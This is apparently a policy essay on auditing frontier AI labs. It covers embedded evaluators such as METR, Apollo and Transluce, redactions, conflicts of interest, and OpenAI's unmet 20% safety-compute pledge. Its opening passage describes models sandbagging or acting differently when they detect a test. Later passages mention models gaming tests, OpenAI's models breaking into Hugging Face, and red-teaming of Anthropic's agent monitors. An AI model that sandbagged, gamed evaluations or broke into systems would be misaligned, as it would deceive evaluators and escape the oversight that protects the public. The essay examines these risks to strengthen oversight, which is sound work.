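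A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A cryptographic proof of its answers would still be valid, and rerunning the test would probably give the same misleading result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, but such an investigation may be inconclusive. An unannounced audit would surprise the lab's staff, but the model might still recognise the test from its wording.

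A judgment that a risk is low is even harder for an auditor to prove. If 5% of amateurs in a trial completed a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 8% completed it with one, an auditor could confirm both figures. Careful experts who accepted those figures could still disagree about whether the lab should release the model, because that depends on how many people would try the task, whether the lab's safeguards would stop them and how much harm a single success could do.

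## How much can outside evaluators see and publish?

An outsider needs the lab's own evidence to judge whether a model is dangerous, and the public needs a way to learn what the outsider concluded. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems and staff. These evaluators can see much more than earlier outsiders could, and they write their own conclusions. But the labs can remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' published reports. When the evaluation group METR published its largest assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

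### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks on the whole company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can show | Feasible in January 2026? |
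| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the lab | How a particular system behaves | Yes, as the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the lab's own statements | Risks across the company, if the lab is basically honest | As a near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions about the lab | Aims to detect deliberate deception | No |
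| AAL-4 | Fewer still | Can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | No |

Only the upper two levels aim to detect deliberate deception, which is how FTX hid its shortfall. An auditor relying only on the false balance sheet that Alameda prepared for a lender could have checked every sum and found nothing wrong.

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the risk report and other material. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

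Auditors who assume good faith can still find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of part of another Anthropic risk report, the lab's published argument about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the report's evidence for this inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

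### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next assessment, METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a lab's models help build their successors, the lab may produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year's work for one person. The evaluators interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

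*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received more from Anthropic than it had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

On 15 October, near the end of this work, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models for the assessment. The assessment therefore shows more about what evaluators can learn from records and interviews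 than about what they could learn if, like ordinary employees, they could look things up or ask colleagues without making a formal request each time.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

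The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than competitors' models are.

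Access to unreleased models' scores improved the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the internal models makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the usual speed. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

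In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The evaluators at METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a model to train.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

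### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

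Mowshowitz writes that one of the missing pieces is the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages that might stop the acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year. That may be the most important finding in the assessment because it concerns what happens next, but the public has little way to check it.

The redactions may also make the public case look weaker than it is. Evidence about what makes research faster would best support a finding that research is getting faster, but it would probably also teach competitors the most. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Readers of the full version might therefore learn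 more without becoming much more certain.

METR's readers are still better off than the people who watched Roger Ver vouch for Mt. Gox in 2013 and didn't learn how little he had checked. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In its October announcement, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports and could require only narrow redactions. Three weeks later, redactions removed most of the key evidence, which is not narrow in any ordinary sense. But the assessment had begun in August, before the announcement, so later assessments may show more.

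The main finding was also easy for Anthropic to allow, because it supported what the company was already saying in public. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The assessment is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would allow an embarrassing one.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

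METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test. METR could compare the public version with a private one, and the two versions differed on the question METR was studying.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

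The public wording was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. But a reader might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Similarly, if a company had promised its bank to keep its debts below twice its annual earnings, a report that the ratio was "below 2" would be accurate at both 1.2 and 1.97, but the bank would want the actual figure to see how close the company was to breaking its promise.

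In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's framework and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra didn't present this as METR's official view.

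METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic controlled the redactions. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic in public, at least over how to interpret evidence that Anthropic has chosen to share. An evaluator that saw only the public report could not have found the gap in the wording.

The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. That was quicker than at Intrade, whose members waited about fourteen months after the end of 2011 for the auditors' warning about that year. But if Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it can make as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's accurate conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions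 change.

### OpenAI's pledge and its terms

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presented the agreements as part of keeping its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise.

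| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it will publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating; six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
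| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems | Findings as the work progresses |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for good results.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's access to the company. Transluce's staff can study a few models, some internal tests, and many records of what models did in those tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable evaluators, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

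OpenAI could still keep the promise. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although the two sides have not settled the details. But as of November, OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman had promised.

Apollo will test only four specific claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine human control. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the lab makes a safety claim and evaluators try to verify or disprove it, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. This method makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the evidence, but an evaluator who tests only the lab's claims may miss a problem that no claim mentions. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on.

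Evaluators particularly want to see what happens before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Labs also use new models internally, often long before release, and the danger may depend on how closely staff supervise them.

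That makes it especially awkward that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses but can't publish results about any such model. An auditor at FTX under similar terms might have been allowed to read Alameda's books but to report only on the American exchange. OpenAI must still let the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

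#### Redactions, delays and attestation

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask evaluators to delay publication. Delay is sensible when an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, because OpenAI needs time to fix the safeguard before criminals read about it. But a warning about a model is less useful if it appears after the model's release.

The terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but unfavourable findings about a lab will often rest on confidential information, so a lab that wanted to weaken a finding could usually find a legitimate reason to remove some of the evidence for it.

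Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reviewed a model's suspicious behaviour for two weeks. If Apollo can confirm this from the company's records, it can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to attest to it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

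One reason for such a rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Another is that staff might speak more freely if they don't expect to appear in a published report. Formal statements are also easier to hold against a company later than casual ones. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the kind of information that records often lack. At FTX, several people knew important parts of the truth months before the collapse. Under a rule like this, an evaluator with no other evidence would have needed FTX's confirmation to publish their accounts.

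In a financial audit, company managers similarly sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor. Auditors can't treat the letter as a substitute for other evidence, because dishonest managers would sign it too. For example, FTX assured Paradigm that Alameda got no special treatment. An attestation from OpenAI would deserve the same caution.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Anthropic says it withholds information mainly because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but, according to Brinsa, argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

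Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is a real safety argument, since anyone who wants AI development to slow down should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it.

The argument is strongest for technical details and much weaker for summaries. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of the experiments that made training more efficient, but very little from reading that Anthropic's research was "roughly" twice as fast instead of "not yet" twice as fast.

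Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to keeping evidence secret even if everybody trusts the evaluators. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game the test. Labs also don't make standard claims that somebody could simply confirm. Cotra therefore thinks the words "verifying" and "auditing" imply a more mature science than exists. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find the flaws in an evaluator's reasoning or develop better methods from it.

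Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has redacted.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the Anthropic assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to every competitor, if they kept it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less confrontational approach, in which the public gets a redacted audit report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one.

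### How close is this to a financial audit?

Shareholders don't see most of an auditor's evidence either. They get the company's accounts and a short opinion, but not the auditor's confidential working papers. So the redactions alone don't make METR's assessment less credible than an ordinary audit, but a financial audit has other protections that make the secrecy easier to accept.

| Feature of a financial audit | Embedded evaluations in late 2026 |
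| --- | --- |
| Access to confidential records and staff | Present, but the lab can refuse requests |
| Conclusions written by the auditor | Present |
| Disclosure of limits on the auditor's work | Present |
| Common rules for what the company reports | Missing |
| Regular coverage of the whole company | Missing; each assessment covers a limited subject |
| Inspection of the auditor's work | Mostly missing, though an OpenAI Foundation committee gets Transluce's full findings |
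| Confirmation from third parties | No sign of it in METR's assessment |

The best feature of these agreements is the evaluators' right to disclose limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its version "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Before these agreements, the terms of such work were rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues complained in January.

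Under these agreements, a refusal or redaction leaves a public trace, whereas an exchange that omits a customer from its proof of reserves may leave none. The protection is incomplete because an evaluator who doesn't know to ask for a document has no refusal to report.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence must say so in the opinion or decline to give one. If the company is listed, investors may then sell and regulators may not accept the accounts. No comparable rule applies to an AI lab. METR could announce that most of its best evidence was missing, but that didn't oblige Anthropic to restore any of it or to hold back a model.

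The lack of common reporting rules affects even honest labs. An accountant can say whether a firm has recorded a loan correctly, because accounting rules define what counts as a loan and how to value it. METR had no such rule for deciding whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description of 1.97, so it could only say that other words would have been more informative.

Third-party confirmation should be easier to add. METR's evidence came mainly from Anthropic's own records and employees, much as FTX's investors relied on FTX's own records and employees. An assessment that depends on a company's records would have trouble detecting falsified data, though nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified any. METR was confident, for instance, that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's cloud providers could have confirmed how many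 chip-hours the company used in total, giving METR an independent figure to compare with Anthropic's.

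## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who could lose a client by reporting bad news has a reason to report less of it. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported truthfully far more often when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. METR takes no fees from AI labs, so it is better placed to report bad news than the auditors whom factories chose and paid, but it still needs a lab's permission to work inside it.

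### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories typically paid much less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up their figures.

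Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 factories. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, while the other factories kept hiring their own. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

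Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported a factory as within the legal limit but a repeat measurement found it over. Many of these readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very low one might have attracted attention. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the factories that hadn't hired them. This suggests that false passes fell because the incentives changed, not because the new system used more honest auditors.

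The factories under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. Truthful audits of AI labs may change the labs' behavior less if no regulator acts on them.

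The experiment can't show whether choosing the auditor matters more than paying it, because all the changes were made together. Duflo and colleagues think that each change supports the others. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors even with some repeat measurements.

### A pledge without penalties

The American chemical industry tried a pledge with no outside auditor. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, with about 180 member companies, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The codes didn't say how much a company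 had to cut its pollution, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies up to 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and they improved no faster. Some analyses suggested they improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half, so members made progress, but there is no sign that the pledge sped it up.

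King and Lenox suggest that a shared pledge can work as a "smoke screen". It makes careful and careless companies look alike, whereas outsiders could otherwise learn something from how differently companies respond to public pressure. The White House Accord could have the same effect, since a careless signatory can appoint an auditor as easily as a careful one.

They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Their example of success is the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which could rely on a government regulator with the power to shut down a plant. The chemical industry's association later replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril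 of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts in companies it had set up for the purpose. Andersen would have risked losing both payments by challenging Enron's accounts. Together they were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have survived without Enron. The partner who ran the Enron account had much more to lose, which is a reason to look at the individuals on an audit team as well as the firm's finances.

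The German payments company Wirecard failed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion it claimed to have in bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking directly with the bank in Singapore. Peregrine's founder had defeated that kind of direct check with a post office box. Wirecard also chose and paid KPMG for a special investigation, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify a large part of the business. So an auditor can give bad news to a client that pays it, and this may be easier when it is hired for a single job and journalists are already asking questions.

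Boeing employed many of its own inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' staff do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. The FAA delegated this work partly because the engineers who best understood the aircraft worked for Boeing, and governments have the same difficulty with AI because the people who best understand the systems work for the labs.

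### What do the labs' evaluators receive?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership since December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses. Accenture would therefore be both Anthropic's evaluator and its commercial partner, as Enron's auditor was to Enron.

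METR has stricter rules about money. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had described a looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* on a forum, where she wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR is not short of money, as its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

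The labs give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell use of those models. METR can't test a model without running it, so giving it access for testing is no more a payment than letting an accountant read the books. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, and that part is a gift worth money.

METR was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's new model. But METR (2026) notes that Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final wording. METR was in a stronger position in its November assessment of Anthropic's research, because Anthropic could redact that assessment but not rewrite it.

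METR has been candid about how its need for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced both this exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices is scandalous, but it shares an incentive with the auditors of Gujarat's factories, who also wanted to be invited back.

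### Conflicts the questionnaire misses

The AEF-1 standard, which Transluce and METR use, also covers conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares it unfavourably with the rules of medical and scientific journals. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether they "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month can answer no, as can one waiting for a job offer from it. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

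One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The standard's question covers only simultaneous employment, so METR could still correctly answer no. METR mentioned the talks anyway in its disclosures, which is where Bak-Coleman found them. Disclosure lets readers discount the work, but taking the evaluator off the project would have removed the conflict.

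A lab's competitor can also have an interest in the audit's result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He points to American heart-disease guidelines, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

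Donors create a less direct conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. The foundation's next wave of giving depends on two AI companies going public. A critical report is unlikely to move a share price enough to affect a particular grant, but a field that relies on such donors will have more money when AI companies do well.

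### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading lab give employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR, and compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. He also traces links between METR and Anthropic through donors. METR has received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND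 Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the $10 million for METR but admits that he can't prove it.

METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, which is a good reason not to rely on METR to watch the whole company. But a small team can still answer a narrow question well, as METR's did in its eleven-week assessment.

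The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can stop working with METR, and METR's staff know this, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, which has legal powers. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, because ending its access after a critical report would make Anthropic look bad. But Anthropic could wait until an agreement ended and then invite a different auditor.

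METR's record since then suggests that its ties to Anthropic haven't silenced it. In November it publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and reported several new weaknesses. But none of these criticisms threatened a product launch or a share sale.

METR has also claimed less for itself than Amodei's comparison implies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability" and that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. Its report on the four companies says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". So METR and Gyges largely agree that METR has no power to hold a lab to account. They disagree about whether its work is still useful, and the November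 findings suggest it is.

The best defence of choosing METR is that few others could do the job. Evaluators need to understand, for example, how a model might fake good behaviour during a test, and many of the people who know this work at the labs or used to. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring, partly because the labs pay so much. This shortage makes METR valuable, but also explains why its evaluators have friends at the labs and why the labs offer them jobs.

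### Who else could choose and pay?

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, to stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay auditors. One option is the Gujarat system, in which every lab would pay into a fund and an outside body would assign the auditors.

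Suppose a lab pays an evaluator 2 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Writing that report would cost the evaluator an expected 0.8 million. If an outside body awards the next contract and ignores whether the lab liked the report, the evaluator no longer faces that cost.

METR charges no fee, so pooled payment would change nothing for it. It risks losing access instead, and would gain more from being assigned by an outside body, if the lab had to admit whichever auditor was assigned. Random assignment would be awkward because SecureBio and Goodfire couldn't easily swap jobs, whereas Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms with similar skills. But the outside body could choose auditors by expertise, as long as the lab had no say.

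Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests without warning. For judgments about risk, which can't be remeasured like smoke from a chimney, two teams could study the same evidence separately and publish where they disagreed. But the lab would have to show its secrets to more people.

Cooling-off periods do more harm while experts are scarce. If anyone who had worked at a lab in the past four years were barred from evaluating any other lab, many of the best candidates would be excluded. A narrower rule could bar them only from evaluating their former employer and require them to sell any shares in its competitors. Job negotiations are easier to handle, because an evaluator can postpone them or leave the project.

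Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors. Gujarat's auditors already had certificates that the state could withdraw, yet 29% of their readings were false passes. Accreditation can keep out unskilled auditors, but somebody still has to inspect the work of accredited ones.

### Who audits the auditors?

After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit board that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the body would inspect.

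The PCAOB did not change the basic arrangement in which companies pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress also did not make auditor rotation compulsory, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it.

The evidence on the board's effect is encouraging but mixed. Some countries refused to let its inspectors examine local auditors of US-listed companies, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to compare those auditors with ones the board could inspect. In a 2016 paper, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. But the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. These figures overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors deliberately pick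 many of the riskier ones, and they don't mean that the accounts were wrong.

The board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let its employees revise their files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspectorate for AI would recruit from a much smaller pool of experts, so it would need strict rules on job offers from the start.

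It would also need standards to inspect against. An accounting inspector can check whether the auditor wrote to the bank. AI evaluation is too young to have many such standard steps, as Cotra points out, so an inspector could at first check only simpler things, such as whether evaluators declared their conflicts, kept their evidence and reported every test. Lawmakers would also have to decide whose audits the inspections covered. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and brokers. FTX was neither, so the PCAOB had no authority to review Prager Metis's work there.

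## What would segregation mean inside an AI lab?

Segregation can prevent problems that an auditor would usually find only afterward, because it keeps an asset out of reach of the people tempted to use it. An AI lab could segregate the computing power it has promised to safety research, the tests it uses to judge its models, and the authority to release them. OpenAI has had public trouble over computing power and release decisions, so its record is a good place to start.

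### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

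Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It received a much smaller share in the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

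Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. A sixth said it had been a problem from the start. Several agreed that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its chips. By their account, the public promise depended too heavily on one person.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. The wording let OpenAI leave out the number if it answered yes. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman repeated this in a post on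 1 August 2024, quoted by NDTV.

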